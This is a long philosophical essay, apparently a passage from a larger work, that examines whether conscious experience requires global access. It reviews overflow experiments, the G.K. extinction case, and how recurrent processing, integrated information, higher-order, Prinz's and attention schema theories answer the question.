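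Block accepts much of this, because experiencing fragments of every letter is already a specific experience of more than four items. He disagrees about how degraded that experience is. Kouider and Dupoux showed masked words for 29 or 43 milliseconds, while Landman's rectangles were in plain view for half a second. What people retained in Sperling's task was also good enough to tell letters apart. But Kouider and his colleagues say that people access the fragments as well as experience them. If they are right, partial awareness is not an example of experience without access.

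The philosopher Ian Phillips has objected that the experiments show what people experienced before the cue only if the cue left that experience unchanged. The brain may not settle what someone experiences until some time after the event. If so, a tone could make the experience of one row specific and leave the others vague. People would notice no shift, because they would never have had a vague experience of the cued row.

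Late signals can affect what people say they saw. *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility* found that a tone after a stimulus could change how often people reported seeing it when visibility was relatively high. The experiment measured only reports, so it can't establish whether the brain's record of the stimulus was already conscious before the tone. Phillips's explanation fits Sperling's short delays better than Sligte's four-second delay, which is long enough for someone to consider what she is experiencing before any cue arrives.

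### How well people know what they retained

Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, compared how well people judge their own answers from iconic memory and from working memory. Iconic memory is the brief, high-capacity store that people draw on when they respond to Sperling's tone. If its contents are as conscious as those of working memory, people should be equally good at telling whether their answers from each are right.

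The 101 participants saw a ring of letters for a quarter of a second. After a delay of either a quarter of a second or eight seconds, one of the letters appeared in the centre. Participants clicked on the place where it had been in the ring and rated their confidence. They had no cue beforehand about where to direct their attention. The researchers added a letter after each correct answer and removed one after each mistake, which kept accuracy close to 50 per cent at both delays.

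As expected, people could handle more letters at the short delay, but their confidence tracked their accuracy better at the long delay. Comay and colleagues measured this as the chance that a correct answer would get a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 means no insight and 1 means perfect insight. The difference was modest, about 0.03 in one analysis. They conclude that the extra information in iconic memory is less consciously accessible. They had also expected people to be overconfident at the short delay, which would have helped explain why vision seems so rich, but confidence there was slightly lower.

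This counts somewhat against the idea that people clearly experience every letter. But Comay and colleagues point out that the long delay gave people eight seconds to reflect, which could have improved their judgements without making the letters more conscious. Annelinde Vandenbroucke and colleagues had earlier found similar insight for both kinds of memory when people only had to detect a change. Even at the short delay, people's confidence tracked their accuracy better than chance.

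Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist on Block's side, doubts that Block's appeal to the brain helps his case as much as he hopes. A workspace theorist can say that the strong but losing groups of neurons maintain a large unconscious store, from which the cue selects a few items for experience. This account fits the neuroscience and the memory results as well as Block's does. The fit between those findings therefore supports Block only if people experienced the uncued items, which his critics dispute. Lamme would instead look for independent signs that the losing activity resembles conscious processing, such as whether it combines separate features into whole objects. One of Landman's experiments gives some evidence that it does. People detected changes in either size or orientation as well as they detected changes in size alone, as if they had retained whole rectangles.

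### Unaccessed or inaccessible?

Suppose Block is right that people experience all 12 letters. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* puts his claim as "we experience more than we can access". The word "can" matters because, before the tone, people haven't accessed most of the letters but can access any row, as the tone demonstrates. An experience is unaccessed if its subject isn't using the information it carries, and inaccessible if she couldn't use it. Like the unnoticed drill, letters that people experience but haven't accessed would refute the view that experience requires actual broadcast, but not QP2.

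In the 1990s, Block argued that Sperling's experiment showed that people have experiences they cannot access, but by 2007 he no longer argued for that. He grants that any one of the items is accessible with the right cue. When Richard Brown criticised a later version of the argument in the blog post *Cognitive Access*, Block replied that his evidence supported experience without actual access, not experience without accessibility.

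A person can access any row but not all three together, and naming some letters seems to erase the others. It is more natural to apply QP2's condition to each piece of information separately than to everything in a person's experience at once. If QP2 required everything to be available at once, experiencing 12 letters would refute it. But each letter can be available to someone who has room for only four, just as a shopper with ten pounds can afford any book on a shelf of ten-pound books, though not all of them. It would count against QP2 if people went on experiencing the remaining letters after the record of them had gone, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they do.

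Someone could also object that information isn't directly available if a person needs a tone before she can use it, since needing a prompt is one of the reasons for denying that blindsight patients have direct access. But unlike the prompt in blindsight, the tone tells her which row the experimenter wants. She could have picked the top row herself, and she names the letters without first guessing and then learning from her guess. She needs to shift her attention, as the listener in Block's example does when she notices the drill.

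Block objects to counting everything within reach of attention as accessible, because people can also shift their attention to things they represent unconsciously. He is objecting to treating such access as sufficient for experience as well as necessary, so his point doesn't count against QP2. Still, a defender of the direct access argument can't relax the condition very far. If "directly available" meant "available after any easy step", Otto's notebook might qualify too, since he can use it whenever he looks at it. The defender needs to allow shifts of attention within what the brain has already registered, but exclude reading a page.

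| Case | Has the workspace broadcast it? | Could the person use it at that time? | If the person experienced it, what would be false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in Sperling's display before the tone | Mostly not | Yes, in any one row | That experience requires broadcast |
| Landman's rectangles during the blank | Mostly not | Yes, any one of most of them | That experience requires broadcast |
| The rectangles people have lost once the second ring appears | No | No | QP2 as well |
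| A face that the patient G.K. says he does not see | Apparently not | Apparently not | QP2 as well |

The philosopher Tyler Burge also argues against availability. He asks why, if people experience the letters before any of them enter working memory, it should matter that the letters could enter it later. This is a good objection to the idea that availability is part of what an experience consists in. It is weaker against Chalmers's version of QP2, in which experience and availability go together by a law of nature. In that case availability doesn't have to produce the experience, since the brain activity that underlies the experience might also make the information available.

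Block argues that access is not part of what experience is, but he allows that accessibility could be causally necessary for it. He points out that air and light aren't ingredients of a banana, yet there would be no bananas without them.

### A face that G.K. says he cannot see

A brain injury left G.K. with visuospatial extinction. He can identify a single object on either side. When there are objects on both sides, he identifies the one on the right and says he sees nothing on the left, because he cannot attend to the left while something on the right competes for his attention. Geraint Rees and colleagues scanned his brain while they showed him faces. His fusiform face area, a region low in the temporal lobe that responds strongly to faces, was almost as active when he denied seeing a face on the left as when he reported one.

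If G.K. experiences that face, QP2 is false. He might be able to use the information if the object on the right disappeared, but availability means being able to use it now. His case is therefore much more relevant than that of Sperling's participants, but the evidence that he has the experience is much weaker, because he says that he did not see the face, while Sperling's participants report seeing the letters.

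Block leaves open whether G.K. experiences the face. The activity might be enough for an experience or might lack something else that experience requires, and G.K. would deny seeing the face either way. Block says that if the activity proves to be recurrent, with signals passing back and forth between visual areas, it would be evidence of an experience that G.K. cannot know about in those circumstances. Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya accept overflow for Sperling's letters but reject it here. They would believe G.K. unless there were compelling evidence against him, and they don't find a brain scan compelling because a region that is receiving signals can look active even when its main neurons aren't firing.

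Block therefore relies on a theory to draw a conclusion about G.K. He would use cases like Sperling's to identify the kind of brain activity that underlies experience, then look for that activity in people who can't access its content. But in Sperling's cases attention could always have accessed the content, so they can't show whether experience depends on the activity alone or also on its content being accessible. The methodological puzzle now applies to accessibility instead of access, and the evidence that people experience uncued letters doesn't solve it.

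Clark and Julian Kiverstein think there is a deeper reason to deny that G.K. experiences the face. In their reply to Block, they doubt that there could be "little isolated islets of experience" that a creature could not draw on in its choices. They argue that an experience has to belong to an agent, and that information belongs to the agent only if it is available to guide what she deliberately does. In Sperling's experiment, they argue, people say they saw every letter because each was available at that moment, even though selecting a few then ruled out selecting the rest. Clark and Kiverstein thus accept much of Block's description of the experiment but still hold something very like QP2.

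Block answers that they are making a claim about the concept of experience and offer no empirical evidence for it. He thinks the concept is too vague to require a link with agency. He adds that young infants may be unable to use what they experience in planning, and that it would be absurd to conclude that they have no experiences. This is a fair objection to a condition that mentions planning, but it is weaker against QP2 because global control can take simpler forms. An infant who looks at a toy, reaches for it and cries when it disappears is already using what she sees in several ways.

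Michael Cohen and Dennett have objected that science could not study an inaccessible experience at all. A researcher's evidence has to come from something a subject says or does, or from a theory tested on such evidence. The objection seems too strong for experiences that are only unaccessed, since a cue can at least show that the relevant information was there. It has more force against G.K.'s supposed experience. Block would answer that a well-supported theory often tells scientists about things they can't observe, such as water too far away for its light ever to reach them. But nobody can yet rule out that experience consists partly of access to it, whereas chemists can rule this out in advance for water.

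If Cohen and Dennett are right, nobody could know about an inaccessible experience, but one might still exist. Block distinguishes the view that such experiences don't exist from the view that science can't determine whether they do, and QP2 requires the first view. If science couldn't investigate the question, it would be as hard to support QP2 as to refute it.

Balog (2008), in *Access to phenomenality*, distinguishes access to what an experience represents from access to the experience itself, and suggests that every experience may require the second kind. Sperling's participants had it, since they could report having a rich visual experience even though they couldn't report every letter. G.K. lacks it for the face on his left. Lycan (2008), in *Phenomenality without access?*, asks how someone could be aware of an experience without noticing it or attending to it. Block replies that in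 the relevant sense a person may be aware of her experience simply by having it, just as she smiles her own smile by smiling. Brown objects that any brain state belongs to its owner in that sense, including unconscious ones. QP2 doesn't settle whether experience requires access to the experience itself, since it requires only that the information in an experience be available.

### Are there two kinds of consciousness?

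Both sides of the dispute assume that it makes sense to ask whether experience and access can occur separately. In 2025 Mudrik and colleagues argued that Block's distinction between the two is conceptually confused. They propose that "phenomenal" and "access" should name two requirements that every conscious state must meet. Access would explain why there is any experience at all, and the phenomenal requirement would explain why an experience feels the way it does. Theories of sensory processing and theories of access would then explain different things, and much of the conflict between them would disappear.

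Phillips doubts Block's evidence but defends the distinction between experience and access. *In defense of a distinction* points out that Block can easily restate it as two conditions, one for experience and one for access, and claim that a state could meet the first without the second. Mudrik and colleagues agree that the two concepts are different, so Phillips can't find any confusion in the distinction.

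Phillips also argues that the proposed replacement is a separate distinction that philosophers already had. Kriegel distinguishes what makes a state the particular experience it is from what makes it an experience at all. Block draws a parallel distinction between the brain activity that separates one experience from another and the background activity that any experience needs. Neither distinction can be used to ask whether there could be experience without access. Phillips calls the proposal "a partisan coup not a negotiated peace", because anyone who believes in overflow would have to give up that belief just to adopt the new vocabulary.

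Mudrik and colleagues, like Cohen and Dennett, argue that consciousness requires access because a state cut off from any possible influence on behaviour would not be conscious. Phillips replies that they are attacking a much stronger claim than Block's. A state could affect what someone does without its content being available for reasoning and report. For example, the face on G.K.'s left might speed up his response to another face, but that influence would be far too narrow to count as global control.

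If everyone adopted the new definition, QP2 would be true automatically, since nothing without access would count as conscious. But adopting it wouldn't show whether there is anything it is like to be G.K. when his face area responds to a face he says he doesn't see. The definition would also weaken the direct access argument. A notebook that failed the access requirement could not, by definition, be part of a conscious state, but someone who suspected that experience extends into the notebook could still ask whether it was part of a state that there is something it is like to be in.

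## What do rival theories require instead?

To decide whether G.K. experiences the face on his left, researchers would need a theory of what turns brain activity into experience. Supporters of several such theories debated at a conference in 2022, and *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) contains their statements and an account of the discussion.

The theorists disagreed most clearly about inattentional blindness, in which people busy with a task fail to notice something in plain view. Lamme, who defends recurrent processing theory, held that people consciously see the object anyway. Boly, speaking for integrated information theory, thought they might experience some of its simple features but not what kind of object it is. Dehaene and Stephen Fleming, representing workspace theory and higher-order theories, held that the brain processes the object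 unconsciously. Nobody could propose a test that all of them would accept. Each answer depends on whether experience requires access and, if so, which system needs it.

### Feedback within the visual areas

According to Lamme, a picture can go through four stages of processing. In the first, signals sweep forward through the visual areas, whose neurons respond to the picture's shapes, colours and movements within about 100 milliseconds. In the second, which may occur by about 200 milliseconds, the sweep reaches frontal areas that prepare actions. The third begins around the same time, when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones and the areas keep exchanging signals. If this exchange spreads to the frontal areas, the fourth stage, the person can attend to the picture, remember it and report it. Workspace theorists call the fourth stage ignition and think consciousness begins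 there. Lamme thinks it begins in the third, with the exchange among visual areas, which he calls local recurrence.

| | Signals stay in the visual areas | Signals reach the frontal areas |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Unconscious detection of features | Unconscious influence on actions |
| Forward and back | Experience without access | Experience with access |

Lamme developed his theory from recordings of neurons. In animals under anaesthesia, visual neurons still respond to features, but the effects of feedback disappear. Masks, which mainly interrupt feedback, stop people from seeing a stimulus. In monkeys, Lamme also found that feedback in the visual cortex could fail to match the animal's report when the animal used a different criterion for responding. He concluded that the feedback is part of seeing and that reporting is separate.

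A 2017 experiment by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues illustrates his reasoning. It used Kanizsa figures, in which several discs, each with a wedge missing, can look like the corners of a shape that nobody has drawn. The researchers tried to work out from activity in the visual cortex how strongly the discs contrasted with the background and whether the brain had combined them into a figure. They could detect the contrast despite a mask or an attentional blink. The mask disrupted the signs of the illusory figure, but the blink did not.

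Lamme would say that people in an attentional blink experience the figure without having access to it, while a workspace theorist would call the same activity preconscious. The experiment is good evidence that combining features requires feedback and can happen without attention, but it doesn't show whether people experience whatever their visual areas combine. To close this gap, Lamme argues that a theory of conscious vision mainly has to explain unity, since we see a face as one thing with a shape, a colour and a place. Dehaene replied in the debate that a theory of consciousness only has to explain what makes such organisation conscious. An agreed case of unconscious perceptual organisation would count against Lamme's view, but so far researchers classify the cases according to their theories.

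Blindsight fits Lamme's theory as well as it fits QP2. *The nature of blindsight* explains that some visual pathways bypass the primary visual cortex. In macaques, 20 to 30 per cent of the neurons in later visual areas still respond after researchers remove it. The paper adds that, on Lamme's view, this forward activity is enough for a patient's good guesses, but no visual experience arises because the later areas can no longer exchange signals with the primary visual cortex. So the patient lacks both the feedback that Lamme requires and the access that QP2 requires.

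According to *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, there is strong evidence that experience may require recurrent processing, but it is unclear how anyone could show that recurrent processing is enough. Lamme doesn't accept people's denials as proof that they had no experience, and the only other sign of experience he can offer is recurrence itself. He admitted in the debate that persuading his colleagues is a major challenge, and compared the situation to quantum physics, where scientists accepted very strange claims because their findings compelled them to. Fleming answered that a strange claim about consciousness might lead researchers away from the phenomenon they set out to explain. The comparison also supports Lamme less than he suggests, because physicists had measurements that contradicted older theories, whereas nobody has a measurement that would differ depending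 on whether unreported recurrence comes with experience.

Another of Dehaene's objections is that if local recurrence is enough for consciousness, the visual and auditory areas might each produce a separate experience at the same time. It is also unclear how a theory built around vision would explain a person's sudden awareness that she has made a mistake.

Lamme holds that local recurrence is enough for conscious experience regardless of attention, access or report. If he is right, QP2 is false. The letters in Sperling's display wouldn't show this, because people could have used any of them. But if an injury cut the visual areas off from the rest of the brain and they kept exchanging signals with each other, his theory implies that there would be an experience whose content could guide nothing. Global access isn't sufficient on his theory either, at least in principle, because a system might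 spread information widely through forward signals alone.

Lamme is less clear about how little recurrence is enough for consciousness. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* gives the strongest version of the hypothesis, that any system that feeds information back from later to earlier stages is conscious, which would include some very simple circuits. Lamme himself ties experience to functions such as perceptual organisation, which feedback happens to perform in most brains, so he need not accept that every feedback loop has experiences.

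### How integrated information theory picks out a conscious system

Tononi agrees with Lamme that processing at the back of the cortex can be enough for experience, but he reasons in the opposite direction, from features that he thinks every experience must have to the kind of physical system that could account for them. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, give the example of someone waking up in a white room. Her experience exists for her. It is specific, since the wall looks white and not some other colour. It is a single whole, and it has definite limits, so that it includes the scene in front of her but not the wall behind her head. It is also structured, with her body on the bed and the bed in the room.

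The theory requires a matching feature in the physical system for each of these. It treats physical existence as the power to affect things and be affected by them, so the system must have this power over itself, in a specific and unified way. Leaving out many details, researchers would look for such a system as follows:

1. Choose a set of units, such as neurons, and hold everything outside the set fixed.
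2. Work out how far the set's present state determines its own next state, and how much it reveals about its own previous state.
3. Divide the set into parts, replace the signals between the parts with noise, and see how much of this power is lost. Find the division that makes the least difference. The loss across that division is the set's integrated information, written φs. If the values for past and future differ, use the lower one.
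4. Do the same for every overlapping set. The set with the highest φs is the conscious system, which the theory calls a complex.

For the next state, the measure used in the second step is:

ii = p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the present state leads to a particular next state, and q is the probability of that next state averaged equally over all possible present states. The calculation uses the next state with the highest ii.

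In a pair of switches that update once a second, each copying the other, the present state completely determines the next one, so p is 1. Only one of the four possible present states leads to that next state, so q is 1/4 and ii is 2 bits. Two switches that each copy only themselves also have an ii of 2 bits. But no signals pass between them, so separating them changes nothing, their integrated information is zero, and they count as two systems. Separating the switches that copy each other removes the signals that set their next states, so that pair has a power that neither switch has alone.

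Larger sets don't automatically score higher. With three switches, q might be as low as 1/8, but if noise reduces p to 1/2, ii is only 1 bit. Albantakis and colleagues call this a tension between expansion and dilution. Adding units can give a system more power over its own states but can also spread that power over too many of them.

The fourth step is the exclusion rule, under which a set of units is conscious only if it has a higher φs than any set overlapping with it. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, a network has three units. The three together have a φs of 0.13, one unit on its own has 0.06, and a pair has 0.17. The pair is therefore the complex, or conscious system. The third unit affects the pair but isn't part of the complex, and the network as a whole has no experience of its own. Similarly, if a group of neurons in a brain met this condition, that group would be conscious,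 while the whole brain and any part of the group would not. Groups that don't overlap could each be conscious. The rule also determines the scale of description, such as whether the units are single neurons or clusters of them.

The rule comes from the idea that every experience has definite limits. Without the rule, a brain might contain a huge number of overlapping conscious systems that differ by only a neuron or two. Albantakis and colleagues choose the set with the highest value because they think a set exists as one thing to the extent that it can't be reduced to its parts. On their view, the least reducible set therefore has the best claim to exist.

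Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, call exclusion a reasonable assumption but point out that, unlike the theory's other starting points, it isn't obvious from introspection. A person can notice that her experience doesn't include the wall behind her, but not whether a slightly smaller set of her neurons has a separate experience. In 2019 the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch raised another worry, that under the exclusion rule a system can stop being conscious just because something outside it changes. This would happen to the pair in the example if the third unit became more strongly connected and the set of three overtook the pair. Such dependence on outside things seems to conflict with the claim that experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues answer that existing for itself means not depending on an observer's point of view, which still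 allows outside matter to have an influence.

### What supports the theory, and what nobody can calculate

The theory's best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which Marcello Massimini and colleagues stimulated the brain with a magnetic pulse and recorded the electrical response at the scalp. When people were awake, the response spread widely and differed from place to place. In deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, it stayed near the site of the pulse and varied little from place to place. Researchers later quantified this difference with the perturbational complexity index, which doctors have used to assess patients with brain injuries. The index is also high in dreaming sleep and under ketamine, when people don't respond but do have experiences.

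Boly adds that the theory explains some puzzling facts about the brain. The cerebellum seems to contribute nothing directly to experience, and she argues that its separate modules would break up into many tiny complexes. During generalised seizures, neurons fire as much as they can, in close synchrony, yet consciousness disappears, so high activity isn't enough for consciousness. The theory's supporters have also tried to explain why space feels extended. In a grid of connected units, the groups of neighbouring units overlap in the same pattern as the regions a person can pick out in her visual field, and much of the back of the cortex is laid out like a grid.

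Barrett and colleagues think the stimulation results support the broad idea that experience goes with a combination of unity and variety, but are not a strong test of the theory's specific formulas. The workspace theory arguably predicts the same results. QP2 can accommodate them too if Chalmers is right that information can be available in dreams.

The more serious problem is that nobody has calculated integrated information for a brain. The formulas require the probability of a system's next state given its present state alone. Under most ways of dividing a brain into units, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formulas don't give a unique answer. Boly replied in the debate that researchers can calculate the quantity exactly for small systems and approximate it for large ones. Barrett and colleagues object that an approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on its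 error. They compare the available measures to gross domestic product, which economists use as a stand-in for living standards although no formula connects the two. They consider the perturbational complexity index a similar stand-in.

This weakens the exclusion rule in particular. The stimulation experiments can support the claim that unity matters without anyone knowing the values of φ. The exclusion rule defines the edge of a conscious system exactly, but it does so by comparing the values of φ for overlapping sets, so nobody can yet apply it to a human brain.

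In September 2023, more than 100 academics signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience, and some of them explained their objections in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. According to The New York Times (2025), they complained that the Cogitate experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims, and that plants might be slightly conscious if the theory were true. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues also argued that the attack revealed a crisis in the dominant approach, which explains consciousness by what a system computes. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, examined the charge critically and looked for lessons for the field.

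The label matters less here than the underlying disagreement about whether consciousness depends on what a system does. Someone who already believes that it does will find it absurd to attribute experience to a system that does nothing, but Tononi's side regards that belief as the point in dispute. Neither side can settle QP2 by accusing the other of bad science.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, illustrated the problem in 2014 with a grid of switched-off logic gates. Φ, the theory's measure of the quantity of consciousness, rises without limit as the grid grows, even though every gate stays off. Barrett and colleagues reply that one number can't capture how rich a conscious life is. According to the theory, the grid would have an unchanging experience of empty space. They concede that it is still counterintuitive for the grid to have any experience at all.

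The reply makes the example less extravagant but doesn't remove the conflict with QP2. The grid has no systems for planning or action that its information could guide, so if it has even a minimal experience, QP2 is false. Global access isn't sufficient either, because the theory identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects rather than a function or computation. A machine could control its behaviour very flexibly and still consist of many tiny complexes. Boly expects consciousness and adaptation to complex environments to evolve together in many cases. The theory therefore allows experience and global control to occur together in evolved animals, but it rules out the law of nature linking them that the direct access argument needs.

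### A state that the mind represents

Higher-order theories also require a kind of access. They hold that a mental state is conscious only if the subject is in some way aware of being in it, which *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* calls the transitivity principle. Suppose someone's visual system represents a red apple. On this view, this first-order representation is about the world and can guide her hand towards the apple without any experience. She consciously sees the apple only if her mind also contains a higher-order representation of her seeing it. A standard example of action guided without conscious experience is a driver who steers safely for miles while thinking about something else.

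*A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience* explains that David Rosenthal, who developed an influential version of higher-order theory, doesn't require the higher-order state itself to be conscious. If it had to be conscious, a third state would have to represent it, a fourth would have to represent the third, and so on.

Supporters disagree about what the higher-order state contains. On rich versions, which Fleming associates with Rosenthal and Richard Brown, it includes everything the person experiences. If a person's visual areas represent green but the higher-order state represents her as seeing red, she experiences red. On sparse versions, the details come from the first-order state, and the higher-order state adds little more than an estimate of how reliable the first-order state is. Hakwan Lau's version describes this as reality monitoring, in which the brain has to distinguish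 activity caused by something in the world from its own noise. On his account, a perception becomes conscious when this monitoring classifies it as real.

Fleming thinks many experiments fail to separate experience from performance. People usually perform better with stimuli they see than with stimuli they miss, so a difference in brain activity might come from better processing rather than from experience. He recommends keeping performance equal while changing what people report. In several studies, researchers altered activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex by magnetic stimulation or by training people with feedback from their own brain activity. This changed how confident people were in their answers without changing how many they got right.

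Fleming, Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues also tested whether the brain tracks whether it sees something separately from what it sees. A cue might lead participants to expect a blank, but to expect a face rather than a house if anything did appear. The researchers could then surprise them about whether there was anything to see, or about what it was. In brain scans taken while participants didn't have to report anything, surprises about what appeared were linked to visual areas, and surprises about whether they would see anything were linked to the medial prefrontal cortex. This fits a sparse higher-order theory well, but it doesn't show that the visual activity would have been unconscious without the prefrontal activity. The confidence results have a similar gap, since a person can be unsure about something she sees clearly. Fleming answers that experience depends on an automatic estimate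 of reliability, which shares mechanisms with confidence but which the person may be unable to report.

This also helps with a common objection, described in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, that higher-order theories would implausibly deny experience to many or even all animals. A mouse probably has no thoughts about its own mental states, but its brain may well track how reliable its perceptions are. However, the simpler the monitoring is, the less it resembles awareness of one's own mind, which was what made the theory attractive. Rich versions can't use this reply so easily, and they face a further difficulty if the higher-order states are in the prefrontal cortex. The details of what people see should then be there too, but *An embarrassment of richnesses* argues that the prefrontal cortex does not fix the content of experience. The missing orientation signal in the Cogitate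 experiment also suggests this. Fleming warns against treating the distinction between the two kinds of state as one between the front and back of the brain. Without that assumption, rich versions are easier to defend but harder to test.

Most higher-order theorists would deny that global access is sufficient for experience. Fleming says the brain may broadcast a first-order state quite widely, and use it to control action, while the person remains unaware of it. In his group's computer model, activity rose suddenly on trials that counted as conscious, much as it does in ignition, but Fleming attributes the rise to prediction errors rather than broadcast. Ignition, which is cited as evidence for the workspace theory, may therefore also fit a theory that doesn't require global access.

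On a higher-order theory, whether global access is necessary depends on how the monitor is connected. Suppose a patient's brain still registers the colour of an apple and treats the signal as reliable, but an injury prevents the signal from reaching the systems for speech, memory and planning. QP2 implies that she has no experience of the colour. A sparse higher-order theory seems to imply that she does, because it requires only that a monitor have access to the signal. Such a case would be strange, and perhaps impossible in a real brain, but a higher-order theorist has no reason to rule it out on principle.

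### Attention and working memory

According to a review of Jesse Prinz's *The Conscious Brain* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Prinz holds that consciousness occurs when and only when a certain kind of perceptual representation becomes available to working memory. He uses "attention" to mean the process that makes the representation available.

Prinz thinks the representation has to be at an intermediate level. When someone looks at a mug, the early stages of vision register small edges and patches of light, and a late stage recognises it as a mug from any angle. In between, the visual system represents the whole shape as it appears from where she is standing, with the handle on the left. Prinz thinks this middle stage matches her experience, because she sees a whole mug from a particular angle.

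That match is the main attraction of his account of what we experience. Inattentional blindness supports his claim that experience also requires attention. Surprisingly, his theory also implies that a person is never conscious of a concept itself, only of the images, words and feelings that come with it, because concepts aren't perceptual representations at the intermediate level. Kemmerer (2015) argues that several findings favour this view and challenge both the workspace theory and integrated information theory, which allow people to be conscious of concepts. Kemmerer admits that his discussion is biased towards this view.

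*Consciousness, Attention, and Working Memory* (2014) cites experimental evidence against Prinz's claims that people are conscious of everything they attend to and only of that, and that attention works by making things available to working memory. For example, people can attend to the place where a masked word appears without seeing the word. Prinz can reply that they haven't attended to the word in his sense, because directing attention to its location didn't make the word available to working memory. This reply is consistent, but if availability to working memory defines attention, experiments on ordinary attention no longer test his theory directly, and he needs an independent way to tell when a representation is available.

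Prinz comes closer to QP2 than anyone else discussed here apart from the workspace theorists. Like Chalmers, he requires availability, not actual use, so he can accept that people experience more letters in Sperling's display than they store. But he requires availability only to working memory, whereas QP2 requires it for global control. In a healthy person this hardly matters, because what enters working memory can guide speech, reasoning and action. But brain damage might leave someone able to store the look of a mug in working memory and unable to use the stored image for anything else. Her perception of the mug would then meet Prinz's condition but not QP2's. QP2 therefore follows from his theory only if working memory always serves global control. Nor is global access sufficient for consciousness on his view, since a concept could be available for every kind of control without being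 an experience.

Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, propose that the brain controls attention better by keeping a simplified model of it, the attention schema. The brain similarly keeps a rough model of the body, including where the limbs are, which helps people move more smoothly. The attention schema leaves out the details of how neurons compete. On their account, it leads people to conclude that they have a subjective experience of whatever they are attending to.

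The theory can explain why attention and awareness do not always occur together. The schema is a model and can be wrong, so the brain may attend to a masked word without the schema registering it. This counts in the theory's favour, but other theories explain the same cases, and the explanation works only if researchers can find the schema without using people's reports to decide when it is wrong. A deeper objection is that the theory explains why people believe they have experiences but does not address the hard problem. A supporter can answer that nothing else needs explaining once the belief is explained. Anyone who thinks experience is more than a belief about oneself will reject that answer, so the theory bears on QP2 only for readers who accept the answer.

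People can say what they are aware of, so in humans the contents of the attention schema must also reach speech and reasoning. But Graziano and Webb's basic mechanism requires only a link between the schema and the control of attention, which falls short of global control.

### Access by which system?

Researchers often divide these theories into sensory and cognitive ones. *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) places integrated information theory on the sensory side and the workspace theory on the cognitive side. The division is useful for designing experiments, but it doesn't separate theories that accept QP2 from theories that reject it. Higher-order theories are cognitive, yet their sparse versions allow experience without global control. Prinz thinks that only perception is conscious, as a sensory theorist might, but he still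 requires availability.

Some theories also belong to more than one family. Graziano's theory resembles a higher-order theory because the attention schema represents one of the brain's own processes. Joseph LeDoux calls his theory higher-order, but according to *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of his book, he ties higher-order consciousness to sustained activity in working memory. That brings his view close to Prinz's, and probably closer to QP2 than Fleming's is.

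Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues argue that consciousness requires access, and they list global broadcast, higher-order pointers and models of attention as mechanisms that might provide it. Someone could agree with them and still reject QP2, because a pointer may reach only a monitor and an attention schema may affect only attention. Many theories require access of some kind, but this supports QP2 much less than it first appears to, because none of them apart from the workspace theory clearly entails that the access must be global.

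The theories differ just as much over where a conscious system ends. Only integrated information theory has an explicit rule for this. The other entries in the table's last column follow from the mechanisms each theory proposes.

| Theory | Is global access necessary? | Is it sufficient? | What sets the boundary of the conscious system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory, as a theory of experience | Yes | Yes, once the information has been broadcast | Which processes exchange information through the workspace |
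| Recurrent processing theory | No | No, unless the information also undergoes recurrent processing | Which sensory areas exchange signals in both directions |
| Integrated information theory | No | No | Which of the overlapping sets of units has the highest φs |
| Higher-order theories, sparse versions | No, but a monitor must have access | No | The first-order state together with whatever monitors it |
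| Higher-order theories, rich versions | Not in general, though LeDoux requires working memory | No | The system that produces the higher-order state |
| Prinz's theory | Only if availability to working memory guarantees it | No, the information must also be perceptual and at the intermediate level | Which perceptual representations attention makes available to working memory |
| Attention schema theory | Not for the basic mechanism | No, the schema must also represent attention to the information | The attention system together with its model of attention |

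## Does direct access keep conscious states inside the organism?

None of these theories puts the boundary of a conscious system at the skin, and the skin plays no part in the direct access argument. That argument relies on QP3, the claim that no state can both involve sensorimotor interaction with outside things and have direct access to information for global control. Even if QP3 is true, parts of a person's experience might lie outside her body, because a device can exchange signals with a brain without going through the senses.

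### Bandwidth and timing

Before Chalmers appealed to directness, he and Clark tried to explain the limits of experience by bandwidth. Clark drew on Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and neuroscientist, who compared the body to a low-pass filter because it filters out fast signals. Walls filter sound the same way, so someone in the next room hears the bass from a hi-fi better than the treble. Clark combined this comparison with the theory that the brain binds information into one experience by making separate groups of neurons fire together, to within about a millisecond. If the body smooths out signals that fast, nothing beyond the nervous system can take part in the binding.

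In the simplest low-pass filter, the proportion of a signal's strength that gets through is:

G = 1 / √(1 + (f/f₀)²)

Here f is the signal's frequency, and f₀ is the frequency at which the filter starts to weaken signals noticeably. If f₀ is 10 cycles per second, a signal at 2 cycles per second keeps 98 per cent of its strength, one at 40 keeps 24 per cent, and one at 500 keeps 2 per cent. Clark gives no value of f₀ for the body, and a single value would make little sense because an arm, an eye and an ear respond at different speeds.

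The differences matter because Eliasmith's point was mainly about the body's mass, which slows the brain's effects on the world. An arm can't follow commands that change 500 times a second, but incoming sound doesn't have to move that mass. People hear tones of several thousand cycles per second, and they locate sounds by differences of much less than a millisecond between the two ears. The eye is worse at timing, so a lamp that flickers a few hundred times a second looks steady. But the eye takes in a great deal at once.

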